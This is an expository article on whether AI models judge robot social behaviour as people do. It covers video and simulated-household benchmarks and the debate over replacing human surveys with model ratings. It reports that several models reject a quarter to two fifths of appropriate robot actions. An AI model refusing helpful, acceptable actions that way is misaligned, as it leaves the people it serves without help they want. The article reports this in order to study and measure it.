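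GPT-4's ratings of what the robot should do next had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with people's when it was given videos, compared with 0.82 when it was given written descriptions. The video result is about level with GPT-3.5's result from text (0.54). With 16 videos, a single correlation of 0.57 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The video and text ratings also came from different versions of GPT-4, which may account for some of the drop.

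Sampling one frame every three seconds probably hurt performance too. In that time, a robot moving at one meter per second travels three meters, and a person can step aside and back. The researchers could follow the events from the frames, but they already knew what had happened.

### Newer models and newer footage

These results date from early 2024, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping at once conflicts with staying safe. The model picks the best of five next actions and the best of five justifications. Always choosing the same option would get both right 25.3% of the time.

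| Benchmark | What the judge sees | What it judges | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoNormia* | Video | A person's next action, in words | 92.4 | 53.7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| *RobotEQ* | One picture | A robot's possible action, in words | 89.6 | 73.9 (GPT-5.5) |
| *RobotEQ-Video* | Video, mostly 6 to 10 seconds | A robot's possible action, in words | 86.9 | 79.5 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |

The rows use different measures, so the narrowing gap doesn't prove progress. *EgoNormia* uses the percentage of questions with both parts answered correctly. *RobotEQ* uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "proper" and "improper", where F1 = 2PR/(P + R), P is precision and R is recall. *RobotEQ-Video* averages macro-F1, accuracy, and two measures of agreement with individual annotators.

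The human scores also need careful interpretation. In *RobotEQ*, people agree with a randomly chosen annotator about 82% of the time, and GPT-5.5 does so about 72% of the time. That gap is 10 points, compared with 16 when both are scored against the majority. In *RobotEQ-Video*, Che and colleagues kept only actions on which their annotators strongly agreed, so the human score describes clear cases. Xu and colleagues kept the disagreement in their questionnaire about companion robots, and on average only 51.5% of participants chose the most popular action for a situation. All the participants had read the same written facts, so better cameras would not remove this kind of disagreement.

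The labels in *RobotEQ-Video* also come from a narrow group of eight Chinese students who were familiar with robots. The researchers used only videos of Chinese people to reduce cultural bias. People in other countries might disagree with some of the labels.

The detailed results of *RobotEQ-Video* show in which direction the models err. The table gives the results for the computer-generated videos, and the pattern is similar for the filmed ones.

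| | Appropriate actions accepted | Inappropriate actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 87.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.1% | 89.2% |

These models reject inappropriate actions about as reliably as people do, but they also reject a quarter to two fifths of the actions that people consider appropriate. A library robot that relied on them would rarely be rude but would often fail to help visitors who wanted help. GPT-4 made the opposite error in 2024 and rated robot behavior too favorably, but the two studies used different questions. Some smaller open models are still too permissive. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B accepted 99.3% of appropriate actions but rejected only 17.7% of inappropriate ones.

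Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was sometimes more permissive than people and sometimes stricter. It accepted loudly scolding a child to keep him away from dangerous medicine, where people wanted something gentler. It also rejected mild help, such as offering a drink of water to clients who had fallen silent during marriage counseling.

### Video of an actual robot

In all three benchmarks, the judge sees the scene but only reads about the action, so the robot's speed, noise and timing are still missing. For example, a video shows a person by a ladder, and a sentence states what the robot might do.

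*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It contains 403 recordings, totaling more than 3,500 minutes, of people talking with Jibo, a tabletop robot that speaks, turns its head and shows pictures on a screen. Some participants had it in their homes or dormitory rooms for coaching. Three trained undergraduates marked moments where the robot behaved well or badly, gave their reasons, and suggested corrections. In one recording, the user leaves the room and the robot continues face recognition as though the user were still there.

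The most common category of reasons was conversational mechanics, which covers turn-taking and interruptions. A vignette can easily leave out this kind of detail, because a transcript doesn't show that the robot started speaking half a second too early.

When more than one annotator marked the same segment, they agreed 91.3% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.76). This is high for social judgments, but it excludes moments that only one annotator marked. The annotators also watched the conversations rather than taking part, and a user who enjoyed the conversation might have forgiven an interruption that bothered an annotator.

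Lee and colleagues tested 18 models on eight tasks, such as detecting an error and choosing a better action. As a baseline, they gave people the same clips and instructions as the models. No model did well on all eight tasks, and a substantial gap between models and people remained. The models that took images received only 15 frames per segment, so part of that gap may again come from moments missing between frames. Jibo also can't move around or pick things up, so the dataset has no examples of a robot driving too close to someone.

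### Failing to see and judging differently

When a model disagrees with people about a video, it may have misread the scene, or understood it and judged it differently. Designers need to know which, because better cameras or more frames would help only with misreading. *SocialCoAct* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots, used different labeling methods for the two. Models drafted labels for what a video shows and experts checked them, but only people chose the fitting action for each conversational turn, since that choice is more subjective.

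One way to separate the two is to compare a model's agreement with people when it reads an accurate description (A<sub>text</sub>) and when it gets the video (A<sub>video</sub>). If C is the noise ceiling, then

C − A<sub>video</sub> = (C − A<sub>text</sub>) + (A<sub>text</sub> − A<sub>video</sub>)

The first bracket is the gap that remains when the model judges a written description of the robot's behavior, and the second is the further gap when it has to judge from video. For GPT-4, A<sub>text</sub> is 0.82 and A<sub>video</sub> is 0.57, a difference of 0.25. Even if the ceiling is 1, this difference makes up 58% of the total gap of 0.43. If the ceiling is 0.9, it makes up 76%. Differences between correlations are only a rough measure, but on this calculation GPT-4's main problem was recognizing what happened in the video.

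Rezaei and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They read the reasoning that models wrote for 100 *EgoNormia* questions and sorted the errors. More than 70% were errors in reasoning about norms, such as choosing an action that made no sense in the setting or prioritizing the wrong norm, and fewer than 25% were errors in perception.

A model that overlooked a detail will usually not mention it in its reasoning, so the share of perception errors may be too low. But the larger difference between the two studies is how they classify a model's misunderstanding of what is happening in a scene. Rezaei and colleagues count it as a failure of reasoning. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift. In the GPT-4 comparison, the researchers had already interpreted the scene in their descriptions, so the same mistake would count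 as a failure of perception. Both studies are consistent with models that recognize most objects and know most norms but often misunderstand what people are doing.

This also explains why written descriptions helped GPT-4 but did much less for the models in *EgoNormia*:

| Questions with both parts right | Question only | With a written description | With the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
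| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |

Rezaei and colleagues argue that the results with descriptions were weak because language captures spatial relationships and visible emotions poorly. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the descriptions, and a person who understood the scene might have written one that made the answer obvious, as Wachowiak and colleagues' descriptions often did.

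Supplying one kind of missing information at a time can also separate the two sources. Fang and colleagues gave models a document about the relevant social norms. This raised the macro-F1 of Doubao, a ByteDance model, from 60.3 to 69.2 on generated pictures, but that of GPT-5.5, the strongest model, stayed at about 72, probably because it already knew the general norms. Che and colleagues instead gave Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, written details of what the video showed, and its performance improved. Examples can help with norms too. Rezaei and colleagues found that five solved questions from similar scenes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random ones raised it only to 41.3%.

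None of these studies gave the same model both kinds of information, separately and together, which would be the most informative test. For a library robot, a person could write two descriptions of each video. One would mention only what is visible ("two people stand in the aisle, and the robot drives between them"), and the other would add the interpretation ("they were talking and had to step back"). If a model agreed with visitors only when given the second description, the designer would know not to rely on it yet to notice a disturbance.

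### A simulated household

A robot also has to act on its judgment. *LUDIUS*, the benchmark with the blue cup of wine, tests this in simulated homes. LUDO robotics and the games company KRAFTON developed it. It has 750 scored episodes, spread over six simulated weeks, and 210 unscored ones that provide background. For example, a resident might mention a favorite drink on Tuesday and expect the robot to remember it on Thursday.

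The simulation makes perception easier than in a real home. The model receives panoramic still images instead of video, along with residents' speech, the speaker's identity, and reports on whether its commands worked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the benchmark can show about timing and turn-taking. The table gives the percentage of episodes each model passed.

| Model | All six weeks | Several people with different wishes | Safety | One family's customs |
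|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 77 | 78 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 71 | 79 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 71 | 86 | 82 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1 | 63 | 77 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0 | 65 | 70 | 77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9 | 62 | 83 | 78 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 69.3 | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 13 | 22 | 37 |

GPT-4o scored low partly because it often wrote a reply as plain text without issuing the command to speak, so the residents heard nothing. Kim and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the robot had at least attempted a socially appropriate response. GPT-6 Astra attempted one in about 89% of episodes and passed 83.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46% of episodes in three of the weeks with a minimal interface, and 80% after the researchers added clearer commands, a searchable memory and better instructions. This suggests that most of its failures with the minimal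 interface were not due to a poor grasp of norms.

The best models still have more trouble with people than with objects. On average, six models passed 87% of the episodes that required remembering something about a resident and 66% of those that required keeping track of what each person knew or believed. In one episode of the second kind, a resident asks for an apple without knowing that a housemate had the robot throw it away. In the safety episodes, the most common failure was that the robot tackled an emergency beyond its abilities without calling another adult.

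The customs in the last column belong to a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the prompt states them. To check whether models were relying on what they already knew about Seollal, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by having children served before elders. They tested seven models, which makes 77 pairs of model and episode. The models passed 57 pairs under the original rules, and 56 of those 57 under the reversed rules as well.

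Current models can therefore follow a stated house rule even when it contradicts custom, but stating a rule doesn't guarantee that the robot follows it, as the 20 failures under the original rules show.

The pass rates don't measure agreement with people in the way that survey comparisons do. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the weekly plans, and a language model wrote the dialogue, the residents' reactions and the scoring criteria, which human reviewers checked. Each episode has only one outcome that counts as appropriate. A second language model decides whether the robot's replies meet the criteria, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of sampled items. This shows that the second model applies the criteria much as people would, but people might have chosen different criteria.

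In one episode, a man asks the robot to keep a surprise wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, who then asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it, or lies. Many people would probably forgive a small lie that protects the surprise, and some might prefer it to an evasive answer that makes her suspicious. Kim and colleagues could test this by showing engaged couples recordings of the robot's different replies and asking them to rate each.

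## Can model answers replace surveys when designing a robot?

The designer of a library robot can survey visitors and staff, or skip the survey and ask a model how they would answer. Psychologists argued about this choice before roboticists did, for experiments on how people judge other people's conduct.

### How far the two sides disagree

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), gave 464 short descriptions of human conduct to GPT-3.5, from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model rated each from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's averages. The researchers called this result a single anecdote and proposed only three uses for models: trying out ideas, testing draft questions, and checking results after collecting human data. They expected models to fail where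 intuitions compete. For example, GPT-3.5, unlike people, did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team. They also warned that most models misrepresent Americans over 65, who are likely to make up many of the patients a hospital robot serves.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that none of these uses replaces human participants. Researchers don't need participants to think of a hypothesis, and a model can corroborate human data only if the data exist. Researchers test draft questions partly to find wording that people misunderstand, and a program that handles text so well won't misunderstand the same wording.

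Harding and colleagues' main argument is about new questions. If a model gives a surprising answer to one, people might think that way, or the answer might reflect some irrelevant feature of the wording. The researcher has to ask people to find out which. Harding and colleagues accept that an unsurprising answer is mild evidence about people's views, but point out that those views change while a model's training text comes from a fixed period.

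Both papers reject fully replacing surveys with model answers, so the dispute is about how much weight to give a model's answer when no one has surveyed people on the question. That is the case for almost every question about a library robot.

*Scarecrows in Oz* (Williams, Matuszek and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models as placeholders for parts of a robot's software that a research team has no time to build properly, such as the part that turns speech into commands. It compares this to the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person does the job of the missing software during an experiment. The paper doesn't propose models as stand-ins for survey participants, but a designer could similarly use a model's norm judgments to get a prototype running, then replace them before the public encounters the robot. Williams and colleagues ask researchers to report exactly which model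 and prompts they used, and why they used a model at all.

### Tests with new wording

Two later papers tested Harding and colleagues' worry about new questions and reached opposite conclusions. One of them, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 of the 464 descriptions and collected new ratings from 374 people. Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded versions. For example, people disapproved of setting traps to kill stray cats (−2.8) but mildly approved of setting them for rats (1.2), while GPT-4o-mini disapproved of both.

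The high correlations for the original wording are less impressive than they look, because people's average ratings for these 30 acts were all either between 2.4 and 3.4 or between −2.0 and −3.5. A program that could only tell good acts from bad ones, and rated them 3 or −3, would have correlated with people at 0.99, but few of the acts a designer wonders about are so clear.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that some of the changed descriptions make little sense, such as one about closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in. They wrote 72 new scenarios that varied features such as the harm done and whether it was intentional, and had 727 Americans rate these and 72 older ones. On the new scenarios, the correlations between four models' ratings and the human ratings were between 0.89 and 0.95.

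Both papers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the difference in their results probably comes from the questions. The models did well on new scenarios in general but badly on ones that keep most of the words of a familiar scenario and change its meaning. Dillion and colleagues are right to object to the mosquito scenario, but the pair about stray cats and rats makes sense. Questions about robots are often like that pair, because a small change in wording can change the meaning, and GPT-4 mostly missed how people's ratings changed when a robot replaced a human.

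Critics also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone, a program that responds as people do to every possible input. The proof implies that failures exist, but not where they occur or how common they are. A designer with a few hundred questions therefore has to check whether the model's answers to them match people's.

### Four uses

How good a model has to be depends on what the designer does with its answers.

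| Use | What the model has to get right | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting survey questions | Which acts are worth asking about | A few wasted minutes, or a norm that nobody asks about |
| Piloting the survey | Which questions confuse people, and how widely answers vary | A second round of recruiting |
| Filling gaps between surveyed settings | How one setting differs from another | Unwelcome behavior in one setting until someone complains |
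| Setting a rule for the robot | The verdict on that act among the people it affects | The same mistake every time the situation arises |

A model's judgments hardly need to match people's when it drafts a survey, because people will rate whatever acts it proposes. The danger is that the model will leave out an act. Designers can guard against this by ending the survey with an open question, such as "What else should the robot never do here?"

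Model predictions may help with a pilot, a small trial of a questionnaire before the real survey. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research? (2026)* had models predict how 189 people would answer 16 questions about preparing for disasters, using only their demographic details. The researchers used the predictions to improve the design but kept them out of the final data, which seems right. Harding and colleagues doubt that a model can find confusing questions, but Dillion and colleagues' 2026 paper reports that models' estimates of how confusing a scenario is track people's ratings. Still, an odd scenario, such as one about an elderly mosquito, is easier to notice than a phrase with two meanings, such as "reading in church."

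A pilot also shows how many people the survey needs. Estimating an average to within half a point takes about 16 raters if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and about 62 if it is 2. Repeated runs of one model vary less than people do, so a researcher who estimated the spread from those runs would recruit too few raters. Dillion and colleagues got better results by asking the model directly for the standard deviation of people's ratings.

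Using a model to fill gaps in a survey is riskier because there are no human ratings for the missing setting. Suppose the designer has surveyed people about the reading room, the café and the children's corner, but not about evening events. The model has to predict how ratings for evening events differ from the others, and a high correlation across acts doesn't show that it can, because people rank acts similarly almost everywhere. The designer can test this by setting aside the café ratings, having the model predict them, and comparing its error with the error from using the average of the other two settings, then repeating the test for each of those settings. If the model doesn't beat the average for any of the three, it adds nothing to the survey. Filling gaps for communities that weren't surveyed is harder still, since the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested could barely predict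 which societies are stricter about ordinary acts such as talking.

A rule needs the most evidence, because the robot will apply it many times a day to people who may be unable to avoid the robot. The model's performance on other acts therefore matters little.

### Correcting a model with a few human ratings

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* restates another argument against replacement: researchers would have to check even a good model against people's answers, and could then use those answers instead. The argument holds if checking means surveying people about every act. But survey statisticians have long known how to combine many inexpensive predictions with a few real answers, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applies a modern version of this approach called prediction-powered inference.

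Suppose the designer wants to know how acceptable people find the robot's possible behavior on average, perhaps to compare two designs. People rate n acts, and the model rates those acts and N others. Let h<sub>i</sub> be people's average rating of act i, and m<sub>i</sub> the model's. Then

estimate = (1/N) Σ m<sub>j</sub> + (1/n) Σ (h<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>)

The first sum covers the N unsurveyed acts, and the second covers the n surveyed ones. If the model rates everything one point too high, the second term is about −1 and cancels the error. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the model is biased, as long as the surveyed acts are a random sample of the same kind of acts as the unsurveyed ones. A designer who surveys only the acts that are easiest to describe will get the wrong correction.

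The method also makes the estimate more precise. Let V<sub>h</sub> be the variance of people's ratings across acts, V<sub>m</sub> that of the model's ratings, and V<sub>gap</sub> that of the difference between the two. Then

variance with people alone = V<sub>h</sub>/n

variance with the correction ≈ V<sub>m</sub>/N + V<sub>gap</sub>/n

With V<sub>h</sub> = 4 and 50 surveyed acts, the estimate from people's ratings alone has a variance of 4/50 = 0.08. If the model also rates 500 unsurveyed acts, its ratings vary as much as people's (V<sub>m</sub> = 4), and the gap variance is 0.64, the variance falls to 4/500 + 0.64/50 = 0.0208, or 26% of 0.08. Averaging the model's ratings over all 550 acts instead of the 500 lowers this only slightly, to 24%. With people's ratings alone, the designer would have to survey about 190 acts to reach a variance of 0.0208.

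Wei and Zhu's gains were much smaller when they applied the method to 83 questions about opinions and health in two large American surveys. Conventional prediction programs trained on earlier answers made the surveys as precise as ones with 7% to 12% more respondents, while the gain from language models was under 3%. But their models predicted individual people's answers, and it is hard to tell what a person thinks from details such as age, education and income. Differences between acts are easier to predict. If a model explains a share R² of the variance, the survey is worth about 1/(1 − R²) times as many answers. GPT-4.5's R² of 0.89 for Americans' ratings of human conduct would imply a factor of about nine, while a gain of under 3% corresponds to an R² below 0.03. No one appears to have measured the gain for ratings of robots.

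A model's ratings can also correlate well with people's but be on the wrong scale. If they are k times as spread out as people's and the correlation is r, the gap variance is (1 + k² − 2kr) times V<sub>h</sub>. In the 90-society survey of human behavior, GPT-5's ratings within a society were on average 1.58 times as spread out as people's, and the correlation was 0.86. With these values, the gap variance would be 78% of the variance of people's ratings, so the correction would gain little. Multiplying GPT-5's ratings by r/k, or 0.54, would reduce this to 26%. The designer can estimate this factor from the surveyed acts, though 50 acts give only a rough value.

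The designer also has to decide which acts to survey. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys (2026)* studies how to divide a fixed budget of human answers among several questions before collecting any. The classic rule in survey sampling is to sample more where the quantity being measured varies more. Suppose half of the robot's possible acts involve approaching people and half involve handling books, and the gap's standard deviation is twice as large for approaching people. A designer surveying 50 acts should then choose about 33 that involve approaching people and 17 that involve handling books.

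### From the average to a single rule

In this example, the gain in precision applies to the average over all acts, whose 95% margin of error falls from about ±0.55 points to ±0.28. For any one unsurveyed act, the designer has only the model's rating plus the average gap. The error of that estimate has a variance of 0.64 + 0.0128, so its margin is about ±1.6 points. Having the model rate another 5,000 acts would make the average more precise but leave this margin unchanged.

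If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 25 of the 500 unsurveyed ratings will be off by more than 1.6 points, and the calculation doesn't show which ones. Dillion and colleagues found in 2026 that models' estimates of their own errors are poorly calibrated, so the model can't reliably identify those ratings either. Errors can also be much larger than a normal distribution would predict, as with GPT-4.5's 4.7-point error for waving to a friend.

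How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that people on average reject an act, C the cost of doing it when they reject it, and B the cost of not doing it when they accept it. The robot should do it only if

p < B / (B + C)

Taking away a book that a reader still needs is perhaps nine times as bad as leaving an unwanted one on the desk, so the robot should clear desks only if p, the probability that people's average rating is below the midpoint of 4.5, is under 10%. The error in the model's corrected rating for a single act has a standard deviation of 0.81, so that rating must be at least 1.04 points above the midpoint, or about 5.5. If a mistake were 99 times as bad, the rating would have to be about 6.4. Surveying 40 people about the act would give an average with a standard error of about 0.32 and lower these thresholds to about 4.9 and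 5.2. A survey is worth paying for when an act's rating falls between the model threshold and the survey threshold, and for any act that could seriously hurt someone. These thresholds don't protect a minority who disagree, because p concerns only the average.

### Other objections and what a designer can do about them

Published survey results in a model's training text can inflate its agreement with old surveys, and they can also spoil the correction. If the model has memorized people's ratings of the 50 surveyed acts but rates unfamiliar acts one point too high, the average gap on the surveyed acts will be close to 0, and the correction will leave the error in place. New survey questions solve this problem. In their 2026 paper, Dillion and colleagues also used a survey of family values in 32 countries that was published after the models' training had ended. GPT-4.1's predictions of each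 country's averages correlated with the real ones at 0.60, compared with 0.95 in the original paper. But the questions and the model also differed, so memorization may not explain the drop.

Asking several models doesn't help much, because their errors are similar. The human ratings correct the part of a shared error that is the same for every act, but not a shared misunderstanding of a particular act.

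The people a robot serves may be nearly absent from the training text. A designer could try to make up for this by describing them in the prompt. Dillion and colleagues gave an older open model, Llama 3.3, the age, education, religion and other details of 16,000 real respondents to the family survey. Its predictions correlated with those people's actual answers at 0.28, explaining about 8% of the variance. A better remedy is to collect human ratings from the group concerned. Wei and Zhu caution that a model can do well overall and poorly for a small group, so researchers have to check the correction within each group. When a group is very small, such as the 12 nurses on a ward, the designer can ask everyone and needs no statistics.

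Developers also replace their models, and Williams and colleagues warn that performance can change between versions for reasons outsiders can't see. A designer can keep using one version as long as its developer offers it, and should record which version produced each answer. After an update, the designer can reuse the human ratings by having the new version rate the 50 surveyed acts, recalculating the average gap, and listing the acts whose ratings have crossed the midpoint. Keeping the old version forever would raise Harding and colleagues' worry again, because people's views will change while the model's answers won't. Views about robots may change especially fast as people get used to them, so the human ratings need renewing too.

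### Whether people have a claim to be asked

In all these replies, a survey is a way of finding out what people think. But even if a model could perfectly predict the ratings of every patient on a ward, the hospital might still owe the patients a say in how a robot may treat them. Similarly, a government may not cancel an election because a poll has perfectly predicted the result, and a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask.

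The claim seems strongest for people who can't avoid the robot. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, note that nurses may not be entirely free to decide whether to use a medication delivery robot, because administrators choose it for them. The paper leaves out bystanders, though it acknowledges that they may have concerns such as privacy. But a patient's visitors, who weren't asked either, may have to deal with the same robot. Williams and colleagues also say that basing how robots talk on internet text goes against a growing practice in robotics of designing robots with the communities that will use them.

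Conversation can also produce design ideas that predicted ratings can't. A nurse who dislikes the robot announcing medication aloud might suggest that it show the message on a screen. If the questionnaire didn't include that option, the model wouldn't have rated it.

However, a survey is a weak form of consultation. A designer who collects ratings from 40 strangers online has asked none of the people the robot will affect. Even the right people have little influence if all they can do is pick a number from 0 to 9. Asking patients about every rule would also burden them, since a robot follows hundreds of minor rules and many patients are tired or ill. Most would probably prefer not to discuss which side of the corridor it should use.

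A hospital could reasonably ask people in proportion to what is at stake for them. Rules about touching patients, passing on information about them or telling them what to do need patients' agreement, however confident the model's prediction is. For minor rules, the hospital could start from a model's suggestions, let patients and staff strike out anything they dislike, and give them an easy way to complain later. Patients and staff would then have decided which matters to leave to the model.
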